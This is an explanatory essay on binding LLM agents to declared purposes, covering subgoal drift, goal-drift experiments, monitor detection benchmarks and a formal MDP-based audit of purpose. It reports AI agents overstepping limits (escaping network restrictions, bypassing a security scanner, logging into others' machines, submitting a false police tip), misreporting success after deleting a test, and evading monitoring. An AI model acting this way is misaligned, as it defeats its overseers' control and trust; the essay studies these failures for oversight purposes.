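# Binding autonomous agents to declared purposes when they generate their own subgoals

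## Declared purposes, autonomous agents and the subgoals they set

Purpose limitation is a principle of data protection law, best known from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a parcel cannot simply sell the address to a political campaign. People apply the same idea to authority. An employee who holds a company credit card for travel may not buy furniture with it, even though the furniture shop would accept the card.

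The principle developed around organisations in which people decide the steps of the work or programmers fix them beforehand. Somebody can check that procedure against the stated purpose. Software agents built on language models follow no such procedure. A person or organisation, the agent's principal, gives the agent a task, and the agent breaks it into intermediate aims, or subgoals, which it chooses itself and revises as results come in. The declared purpose is the end, stated in advance, for which the agent received its task, data or authority. The principal approves this purpose, but the agent spends nearly all its time on subgoals that the principal may never see.

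### How an agent works

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "agent" for a system that runs such a model in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, then acts, usually by calling a tool such as a web search, a database query or a command that issues a ticket. It observes the result and the loop starts again, with a new plan if the old one failed.

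The model acts on the database only through software called the harness, which turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. Further software, the scaffold, supplies particular tools and memory. The harness can therefore hold an action back until a person approves it.

Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" carefully. In their usage, an agent "plans" when it produces output that we would associate with planning if a human had produced it. The word does not imply that the agent understands or intends anything. The same caution applies to "subgoal".

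Software that acts on delegated goals long predates language models. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, trace the idea to the late 1980s and early 1990s, and blame its slow start partly on the difficulty people had in telling an agent what they wanted. A human assistant booking a trip from London to Delhi knows that saving £10 is not worth a nine-hour stop in Moscow. Early programs lacked this background knowledge, and nobody could write it all down for them. Language models eased the problem because they can fill in much of what a request leaves out. AutoGPT, which appeared in 2023 and which Wooldridge and colleagues count as the first agent platform built on a language model, made purposes hard to police by repeatedly splitting a task into smaller ones until it could execute each directly.

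An agent may also delegate part of its work to another agent, inside or outside its organisation, and the second agent then plans its own steps. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) set out to control long-running agents. Such an agent might split up a request, delegate some of the parts, change course when an operation fails and merge the results, all before it does anything an outsider would notice.

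### How long agents work unattended

The usual measure comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, added to METR's chart in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added tasks that take people far longer. Some capabilities were still improving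 exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); on the original chart, task length had doubled every four months.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, in human hours. METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean two hours of unsupervised work, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than the humans. The exact number is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models remain weaker at tasks that take judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design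 new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

METR's definition of a long task matters more for purpose limitation than the headline number. Its model case is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Nobody can list the steps of a task like debugging in advance, so as horizons lengthen, agents take on more work whose subgoals the principal could not have read beforehand.

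Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn. These data come from a single product and are now nearly a year old. More recent accounts describe longer work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, though they fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one category. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a software design article from November 2026, covers agents whose tasks last days or weeks, including time spent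 waiting for people and other systems while circumstances change.

How much of this a person sees depends partly on habit. Newer users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention. But stepping in when something looks wrong is different from vetting each step before the agent takes it. Among Anthropic's customers more widely, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic attributes this partly to the number of steps, since approving every one becomes less practical as they multiply.

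### Access control and purpose control

Computer systems have long used access control to limit who may carry out which operations. In *On Purpose and by Necessity*, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt show what this method omits, using the example of a bank employee, Alice, and a customer, Bob. If Alice may read Bob's account balance, she may read it for any purpose, whether to manage the bank's relations with him or to sell information about his finances to credit agencies. The database receives the same query and returns the same number in both cases. Purpose control would have to distinguish them, since it concerns the purposes for which someone may act.

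Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Basin and colleagues wrote that they could not find the purpose of data use in the code of even ordinary software. A programmer can search an online shop's code for every line that uses an email address, but no line will record what the address is for. Staff who can write to all registered customers can use the same function to send a warning about late deliveries, a product offer or an appeal to vote for the sender.

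Their remedy was to treat a company's business processes as its purposes. Each process, such as purchasing or marketing, gets a formal model with a beginning, an end and marked points where it collects or uses data, and an auditor can compare the software with the model. This is sensible for a shop, but an agent composes its process while it works, so when the principal states the purpose, there is no model of the steps to audit.

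Stricter checks on single actions do not solve this problem. Zhu and Wang give a small example in which an agent has the job of diagnosing a failed software release. It is permitted to select an unreviewed version of the program, record a review, and send live traffic to the selected version. Doing all three in that order is fine, but if the agent skips the review, customers end up on unreviewed code even though every action it took was permitted. The last action is the same in both runs, so a check of that action alone must give the same result. The deciding fact in this example is whether a review came before the action being checked, whereas in Alice's case it may come afterwards, because the sale to the credit agency follows the query.

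### Specifying, checking and enforcing

The question of whether a declared purpose can bind an agent consists of three smaller questions, and answering one can leave the other two unanswered.

An agent's purpose is hard to specify. "Rebook the passengers" is easy to write, but it omits most of what the airline means by it, just as a request for a flight to Delhi omits the traveller's views on Moscow. A broader purpose, such as "serve our customers well", allows almost any subgoal, including some that the customers would hate.

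To check that an agent kept to its declared purpose, someone has to judge whether a given step was taken for that purpose, even if the purpose is clear and the log of the agent's actions is complete. The log of Alice's queries, for example, does not include the reasons for them. Unlike databases, agents produce text about why they act as they do, but how far anyone should rely on that text is a hard question.

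To prevent an agent from misusing data, a control has to stop the step before it takes effect, without blocking the replanning that makes the agent worth using. An auditor may discover the misuse a month later, but by then the data has already gone out. A control can also enforce the wrong rule. A company may hold its agent perfectly to a list of permitted tools when the list poorly describes what the agent was for.

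### The airline's agent

In an invented case, a storm closes an airport and an airline has to cancel several dozen flights. The airline tells its agent to rebook the passengers on those flights, and that instruction is the whole declared purpose. The agent has credentials for the booking system, the customer database and a channel to partner companies, because the staff who used to do the job had them. Access control would therefore allow everything the agent does below. Agents do sometimes drift indefensibly from their tasks, but this one has not obviously malfunctioned. It has divided the work into five subgoals and can offer some rationale linking each one to the rebooking.

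(a) It reads bookings and contact details. The agent needs to know who people are and where they were going to rebook them. The risk is that it might also open the bookings of passengers on flights that are still running to find free seats, and one booking often contains a whole family's details. Zhu and Wang mention a recovery step that uses a permitted tool but widens its reach from one account to every account. The same could happen in a booking system.

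(b) The agent reads stored medical notes to choose seats. A passenger who cannot bend one knee will be glad of the right seat, but they told the airline about the knee to get help on a particular flight and may not expect software to open the note months later. The agent could have offered a choice of seats and let people say what they needed. To find passengers with a relevant condition, it also has to read the notes of many whose conditions don't affect where they sit.

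(c) It predicts from past purchases who will accept a late flight without complaint. Seats are scarce after a storm, so the agent has to decide who flies last, but this method uses passengers' purchase history to find those who will tolerate worse treatment, and penalizes them for their patience. The airline also asked only for passengers to be rebooked and said nothing about complaints, so an agent that starts to count a quiet passenger as a success has changed what it means to finish the job.

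(d) It sends passenger details to a hotel's agent. Some passengers will need a bed for the night, and the hotel needs a name to hold a room. But the airline's instruction did not mention hotels, and once the details leave, another company's agent will plan its own steps with them. Sharing a name and an arrival time is very different from sharing the full customer record, with the medical note from (b) still attached. The agent may nevertheless send the whole record because that may be easier.

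(e) It saves the preferences it has inferred for future bookings. The current rebooking does not need this file, which will still exist after the last stranded passenger is home. Many passengers would welcome an airline that remembered their dislike of early departures, as a good travel agent does, but they did not supply these preferences. The agent guessed them from what people did during the disruption, and it may record that a traveller prefers early flights when she took the 6 a.m. flight only because it was the last one left.

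## How subgoals come to depart from the task

A subgoal departs from the declared purpose when it leads the agent to exceed what the principal approved or to drop a condition the principal attached. The airline's agent did this when it saved its guesses about passengers' preferences. Drift occurs when an agent's working goals move away from the declared purpose during a task.

### Five kinds of departure

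Zhu and Wang describe several ways in which planning can expand a task, and their account yields five kinds of departure.

An agent can widen the scope of its task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, imagine a coding agent that is allowed to change certain files but gradually moves into forbidden directories. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which a model found that a computing resource it had been using was gone. The model then logged in to the same user's other machines and tried, unsuccessfully and without good reason, to enter machines belonging to other employees.

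An agent can also settle for a proxy, a goal that resembles the real one but is easier to reach. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces a coding session in which an agent had to update a set of tests that check whether the parts of a program work together. The agent could not convert one test, so it deleted that test and announced, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests.

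Steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. The airline's agent may send hotels the names of tonight's guests, and it may give a courier home addresses for delivering lost luggage. If the courier gets both lists, it can tell which homes are empty tonight. *SafetyDrift*, a paper that Zhu and Wang cite, therefore predicts the risk of a violation from everything accumulated during the run.

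Constraints can get lost when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the airline tells its agent to find hotel rooms but to keep the medical notes private. The agent asks a second agent to "arrange suitable rooms for these passengers" and attaches the full records. The second agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still break the airline's rule, because the first agent did not pass the rule on. Zhu and Wang cite a position paper on "constraint drift", which argues that a constraint has to stay in force across memory, delegation, tools and audits. Even a single agent can lose guidance if it does not save it. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small model set its own tasks and occasionally gave it feedback. The model adjusted its next task sensibly but did not save the feedback, so the adjustment soon disappeared.

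Finally, an agent can keep following a plan after the circumstances that justified it have changed. The airport reopens at noon, but the agent keeps moving passengers off an afternoon flight that will now leave on time. Each rebooking would have been right an hour earlier. A change in the airline's own rules can also make a plan outdated.

### Telling departures from mistakes and attacks

Agents also fail in ways unrelated to purpose. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) sort failures with a series of questions about the step that went wrong, starting with whether the user authorised the action. An agent asked to compare hotels goes beyond its task if it books one, but makes a factual error if it reports a $120 price as $90. The remaining questions cover failures such as trying to edit a document with read-only access, sending money without confirming the recipient, and reporting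 an email as sent after the email tool returned an error.

Wang and colleagues label a step by how it went wrong, regardless of the harm it did. An email nobody asked for counts as unauthorised even if the harm was a leak of private data. This suits purpose limitation, where what the principal approved also comes before who was harmed. Stale plans fit less well because they usually begin as an ordinary mistake about the state of the world. They become departures when the agent uses authority it held only under the old circumstances.

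In an injection attack, somebody plants text in a web page, an email or a document, and the agent treats it as an order and works for the attacker's purpose. A defence can try to keep untrusted text away from the agent's decisions. That would not help in a hospital scenario from *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates a departure without an attacker. An agent is summarising patient records for doctors during an emergency. More patients are on their way, and a doctor wants the next summary quickly. Although nobody intends harm and all the software works, the agent proposes sending the records to an outside service that would process them faster.

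Chen and colleagues distinguish this case from malicious input, harmful training, a model's lack of ability and faults elsewhere in the system. They tested 21 models in scenarios of this benign kind and found that risky behaviour was common across the models. Another language model wrote the scenarios and supplied each agent with tools, including the outside service in the hospital scenario. The results therefore show what agents do when a tempting shortcut is available, but give little evidence of how often one arises in real work.

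OpenAI told a model to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, the company's workplace chat. The contest's organisers had instructed all participants to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the organisers' instructions instead, and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on its access to the outside network. This resembles an injection attack in that the model followed outside text over its principal's instruction, but the organisers had written that text for everyone and meant no harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

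### The goal-drift experiments

In 2025, Arike and colleagues tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long task. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later researchers still use the design. The agent plays a portfolio manager in a simulated stock market, where each step is one quarter of trading. Its system prompt, the instructions it receives at the start, gives it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every stock suits either this goal or a competing one, such as profit, so researchers can tell from the agent's trades which goal it is following, without relying on its explanations.

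The main drift score compares two runs. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when nothing disturbs it and 60% in the test, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum is 1.

In one set of tests, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of successful competitors, which favoured the competing goal but never instructed the agent to adopt it. Arike and colleagues ran four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) with 20 random variations each. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions. Adding a few sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the competing one reduced drift significantly in every case.

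How much of this was drift is debatable. A human manager with a one-line goal and a stream of pleas from pension funds might also conclude that the employer wanted some balance. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, values that the models' training had encouraged.

In another set of tests, closer to the problem of subgoals, the prompt told the agent to make money first, as a means of cutting emissions, and to switch to that goal once the fund had reached a certain size. The researchers varied how long the agent spent making money and then watched the next ten steps. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the subgoal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the subgoal had lasted 64 steps and filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments a model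 processes).

All four models did worse at undoing what they had done. They tended to keep stocks they had bought for the subgoal, even though the prompt told them to sell. The airline's agent would make the same kind of error if it stopped collecting preferences after the storm but kept the file.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the money-making phase with filler of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instruction could not explain much of it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies there were, the worse the agent did afterwards. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If so, a long and successful subgoal increases the risk of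 drift, because it fills the record with examples of the agent doing something other than its final task.

The successor study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026), ran the same market with newer models, all from 2025, and kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. Under pressure from emails and news, the newer models showed practically no drift in 30 steps. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and gave its history to a newer model, which acted for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

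In a harder version, the weaker model pursued a subgoal for 32 steps, then continued for ten more after it should have switched, before another model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that returned to zero drift within ten steps every time. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money on it, but did not sell what the weaker model had bought. Companies create this kind of handover when they assign routine steps to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, so the better model's record alone is not enough for them to judge the risk of drift.

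Menon and colleagues also changed the goal halfway through a run by editing the system prompt without announcing it. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A principal who narrows a purpose while the agent is working therefore cannot assume that editing the instructions is enough to redirect it.

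A second setting was an emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest. The score counts helping the sickest as drift, because this kind of experiment measures whether the agent keeps to its declared purpose, not whether that purpose is good. The effect of a bad history depended heavily on the setting, and with five runs per experiment the evidence is preliminary.

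### How often agents depart from their task

Neither trading study gives a rate for ordinary work, because the researchers built the conflict into every run. Zhang looked at 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection and from the traffic of Transluce, which published the work. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of the sessions and severely misreported success in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. The cases include agents that merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation and agents that falsely claimed another agent's approval. Counting milder departures and other kinds, such as reading more data than the task needed, would add to these figures.

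Anthropic's monitoring figure seems far lower, but it is measured per completion, meaning a single response, rather than per session. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in a session. If a session has 200 and the violations are spread at random, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of sessions. The two sources define violations differently, so the match is only an illustration, but the same behaviour can look negligible or routine depending on the unit.

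Any count of departures also depends on how well someone can recognise them in a log. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark to test this, using 596 records of agents at work that average 24 steps and involve no attacker. The researchers made most of the 430 unsafe records by inserting one to three failures into a safe record. The proportion of unsafe records is therefore a design choice and does not estimate how often agents fail.

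In the main test, language models and trained people judged records and were scored from 0 to 100 on a combination of how many failures they found and how many of their alarms were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at deciding whether a record was unsafe, scoring 80 against 91 for people. When judges also had to find the faulty step and identify which of the five kinds of failure it was, the best model scored 46 and people scored 82. The models were also worse at telling unsafe records from safe ones when they saw only the opening part of each, much as a monitor would while the agent was running. Records containing a risky action were cut off after the first one. The best model score fell from 80 to 64, and the models tended to call unsafe records safe.

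Real logs are probably harder than the benchmark. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate records, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that all three accepted, which excluded the 29% on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the excluded records may have been badly made, but others may be cases where people cannot agree on whether the agent overstepped.

Tests may also overstate how badly agents behave. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests, some of them substantially. This is reassuring about real use, but it also means that a benchmark's failure rate is not a reliable forecast of the failure rate in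 real use.

Serious departures plausibly occur in a few per cent of coding sessions, but no comparable figure exists for agents that handle customer records or bookings.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models depart from the task less often than older ones on the same test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that in Anthropic's tests of destructive actions, the failure rate was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Menon and colleagues found almost no drift in their first experiment, which fits this trend.

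Both sources also show that the gain can be fragile. When Anthropic's testers supplied the opening of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases. The older Opus 4.6 did worse, at 40–48%, but both rates were far above 0.8%. Like the models that took over GPT-4o mini's portfolio, Mythos Preview did much worse when it had to continue something it had not started.

Greater ability also creates a new difficulty, because a more capable model may keep trying when it is blocked. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier. The model that broke out to submit its contest entry was trained for very long tasks and often kept trying. On another problem, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and when a security scanner blocked the attempt, it found a way around the scanner. OpenAI says that each step in such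 a sequence can look acceptable on its own. A weaker model with the same instructions would have done less harm because it would have given up.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. It paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions and added a monitor that follows the whole run. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In the several weeks after it restored access and before it published its account in July, it had seen no serious circumvention.

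People will see fewer departures per task only if the rate per step falls faster than tasks grow. If the rate halves while tasks become four times as long, departures per task double. The published figures cover too few models and too many different tests to show which is changing faster.

### Vague instructions

Some apparent drift is just an agent filling a gap in its instructions in a way the principal dislikes. Researchers could measure this in the trading studies by changing only the prompt. Menon and colleagues tested one prompt that told the agent to use its whole budget, including money tied up in stocks it already held, and one that left this out. With the explicit prompt, GPT-5-mini went from struggling to following the goal consistently, so vagueness explained most of its trouble. Vagueness explained little of the other models' trouble, since most improved slightly or not at all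 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got marginally worse.

In Hsu and Arnesen's safety tests, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the test was about did. Naming the right objective moved the results in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also showed the largest gap between tests and real use. An agent's understanding of a situation's purpose seems to shape its behaviour, which is a good reason to state the purpose as well as the task.

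Vague instructions do not always lead to overreach. Nachkov and colleagues' agent could refine or replace the user's request, but it handled detailed instructions reliably. When it failed on ambiguous ones, it mostly gave up early or explored too little. That was a small model in 2025, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a persistent model will respond differently to ambiguous instructions.

The hardest case to classify comes from a test at Anthropic in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it might have seen somebody matching the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited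 logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Anthropic's list of prohibitions left a gap, as any such list will. But the purpose was to try out example tasks, and a human tester with the same list would hardly have concluded that it allowed false evidence in a murder case. Stating the purpose more clearly might have helped more here than adding prohibitions.

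In most of the other cases that Anthropic disclosed, a gap in the instructions is a weaker excuse. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) covers incidents on real websites, some of them belonging to federal, state and local government. In most of these incidents, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. An agent can infer something about what others permit from a restriction, even when the principal's instructions do not mention it. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

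The principal can also give the agent a false picture of the world. Anthropic found the earlier incidents by searching 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, where they attacked real systems. The Next Web blames the faulty setup. Anthropic's September 2026 review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, also faults the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Better instructions would have prevented these attacks, as would agents that stopped to check when the facts no longer fitted what their principal had told them.

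## When an action counts as being for a purpose

Deciding whether an agent has departed from its task requires knowing which of its steps were for the task. Earlier methods of enforcing purpose rules relied on people to label actions or workflows with purposes by intuition, and software then compared the labels. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, proposed a definition that a computer can apply, in which an action is for a purpose if whoever took it chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

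Their main example is a hospital physician who takes a patient's X-ray and sends the medical record to his own private practice, which runs a new test on X-ray images. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets him share the record for treatment but not to enrich himself, and sending it looks the same in both cases. Sending it to find out what is wrong with the patient counts as treatment even if the test fails, while sending it for the fee does not, even if the patient happens to benefit.

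### Plans, rewards and redundant steps

To say exactly what planning is, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- a finite set of states, the situations the planner can be in;
- a finite set of actions;
- a transition function t, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function r, which gives a number for each action in each state;
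- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

The reward function represents the purpose by assigning a higher number to an action the better it serves that purpose in a given state. Numbers suit purposes like marketing, which a company can serve better or worse but never finish.

A strategy picks one action for every state. Its value in a state s is the reward for the action a that it picks there, plus the discounted average value of the states s′ to which that action may lead:

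V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s, a)(s′) × V(s′)

A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value in any state. Someone who planned perfectly and cared only about this purpose would follow an optimal strategy, so they would take only actions that some optimal strategy contains.

Optimal strategies can still include pointless steps. Once the physician has made his diagnosis, sending the record again does not change the total reward, so the equation does not rule it out. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add a Stop action, which gives zero reward from then on, and discard any optimal strategy that continues where another optimal strategy would have stopped.

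They call a step redundant if the physician could drop it, leave the rest of his actions as they were, and achieve just as much. A step can be non-redundant without being necessary. Suppose he has to consult one of two equally good specialists. Neither is necessary, because the other would do. But once he has sent the record to one of them, dropping that step would leave the patient without a diagnosis, so the step is non-redundant and counts as being for treatment. Likewise, if the airline's agent can put a passenger on any of three later flights, its choice counts as being for rebooking.

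### Auditing the physician

The 2012 version of the work, Tschantz, Datta and Wing's *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, gives the physician's situation these numbers:

| Situation | Action | What follows | Reward for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient arrives | Take X-ray | Clear image (probability 0.9) or unclear image (0.1) | 0 |
| Clear image | Diagnose | Case closed | 12 |
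| Clear image | Send record | He can still diagnose, one step later | 0 |
| Unclear image | Send record | Test succeeds (0.8) or nobody ever finds a diagnosis (0.2) | 0 |
| Test succeeded | Diagnose | Case closed | 12 |

The discount factor is unspecified, so this example uses 0.9. With a clear image, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending the record first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. With an unclear image, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and stopping is worth nothing. The best plan for treatment is therefore to send the record only when the image is unclear.

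An auditor with this model and a log of the physician's actions can run an algorithm called AUDIT. It first checks that the logged events are possible in the model, then computes the best achievable value in every state. Next it goes through the log and reports a mismatch if an action was worth less than the best available one, or if the physician should have stopped because the action could add no further value. A mismatch means that nobody planning perfectly for treatment would have produced this log.

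Suppose the log shows that the physician took the X-ray, found it clear, sent the record anyway and then made a diagnosis. The algorithm compares 10.8 with 12 and reports a mismatch. If a rule allows him to share records only for treatment, the mismatch proves that he violated it.

If the image was unclear, the log contains the same three actions, but each was the best one available, so the algorithm flags no violation. The physician may still have sent the record for the money. Tschantz and colleagues model profit as a reward of 9 for sending the record and 0 for everything else. When the image is unclear, sending the record is the best action for both treatment and profit, so if the physician denies a profit motive, no auditor can refute him from the log.

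They also claim that his whole strategy would be optimal for profit, but their own numbers contradict this. A physician who cared only about profit would also send the record when the image was clear, since that earns 9 and diagnosing earns nothing. About 90 of every hundred patients would have clear images, so his needless referrals would reveal his motive. He could plausibly deny that motive in the case of a single patient. So could a physician who enjoys the fee but collects it only when treatment calls for a referral anyway.

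### Only for and not for

The physician was under an exclusivity rule, which allows an action only for named purposes. A prohibitive rule forbids an action for a named purpose. Yahoo, for instance, promised not to use the content of stored emails for marketing. The same algorithm serves both kinds of rule, but the auditor runs it with the permitted purpose in one case and the forbidden purpose in the other, and a mismatch has opposite meanings:

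| Rule | Mismatch | No mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Share records only for treatment | Violation | Inconclusive |
| Do not share records for profit | Compliance | Inconclusive |

Tschantz and colleagues think it is practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an exclusivity rule. The auditor would have to rule out every other purpose that could have led to the same actions, and in any realistic setting there will be some. They add that this matters little, because a physician whose actions fit the rule is doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons.

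That reassurance is weaker when the harm comes later. The airline's agent reads the same contact details whether its purpose is to rebook passengers or to start a file on them. Its log will fit the permitted purpose until it saves the file, when it already has the data.

Prohibitive rules seem easier to audit because a mismatch between the log and the forbidden purpose clears the suspect, but people with two motives can exploit this. If the auditor tests the full log of the physician who referred a patient with a clear image, the algorithm reports a mismatch with profit because he went on to diagnose the patient, which earned him no profit. The diagnosis therefore clears him even if he made the referral for profit. The auditor can avoid this by ending the log at the referral, but then has to know in advance which action is suspicious.

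When a log fits a forbidden purpose, Tschantz and colleagues advise the auditor to test it against the permitted purposes too and investigate only if none of them fits. This saves work, but it misses people who acted for the forbidden purpose if their actions also fit a permitted one. Their 2011 report therefore recommends rules against conflicts of interest. For example, a hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first, although this will prevent some useful referrals.

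### Several purposes at once

Most people act for more than one purpose, and Tschantz and colleagues found this hard to fit into their account. They can handle purposes that a planner considers one after another. In that case, an action is for the purpose the planner was pursuing when it chose the action. For example, Yahoo has promised not to contact children for marketing. Suppose it renames its games site for marketing reasons and then writes to its users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks. The marketing decision caused the message, but Yahoo chose to send it while planning for customer service, so the message is for customer service and does not break the promise.

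It is harder to tell which purpose an action is for when a planner weighs several purposes together. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but he has time for both only if he flies. The conference has offered to pay his travel expenses. Its auditor might say that the flight to Washington was for his employer, because without the meeting he would have driven. But his employer is unlikely to pay for a flight to Washington. If each flight is for both purposes, since he took it only because he had both in mind, then the conference should help pay for his flight to New York, which seems absurd.

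The airline's agent is in the traveller's position if it tries to rebook everyone while keeping complaints low. Designers usually combine such aims into one weighted score. An agent that reads passengers' purchase history to raise that score has a clear reason for every step, but we cannot tell from the score which of the two purposes the reading was for.

### What people think "for" means

Tschantz and colleagues tested their definition against ordinary usage. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 187 responses after excluding 20 people who had answered simple factual questions wrongly. In the survey, a hospital promises to share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat that patient. A case worker shares a record, and the four versions differ in the case worker's goal and in whether the treatment works.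 Participants said whether the case worker had obeyed the hospital's policy.

| Case worker's sole goal | Treatment | Obeyed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| Reduce hospital costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| Reduce hospital costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

Several earlier enforcement methods implicitly took the rival view that an action is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose. Almost no participants applied this view when the plan was good but the treatment failed. More did when a cost-cutting plan happened to cure the patient, and about a quarter thought the case worker had obeyed the policy.

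The survey is good evidence that people care about the plan when they know it. But each story stated the case worker's goal, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led participants to think in terms of plans. An auditor has no such statement of the goal. The case worker was also human, and people may judge software more by its results.

### Using what one has already seen

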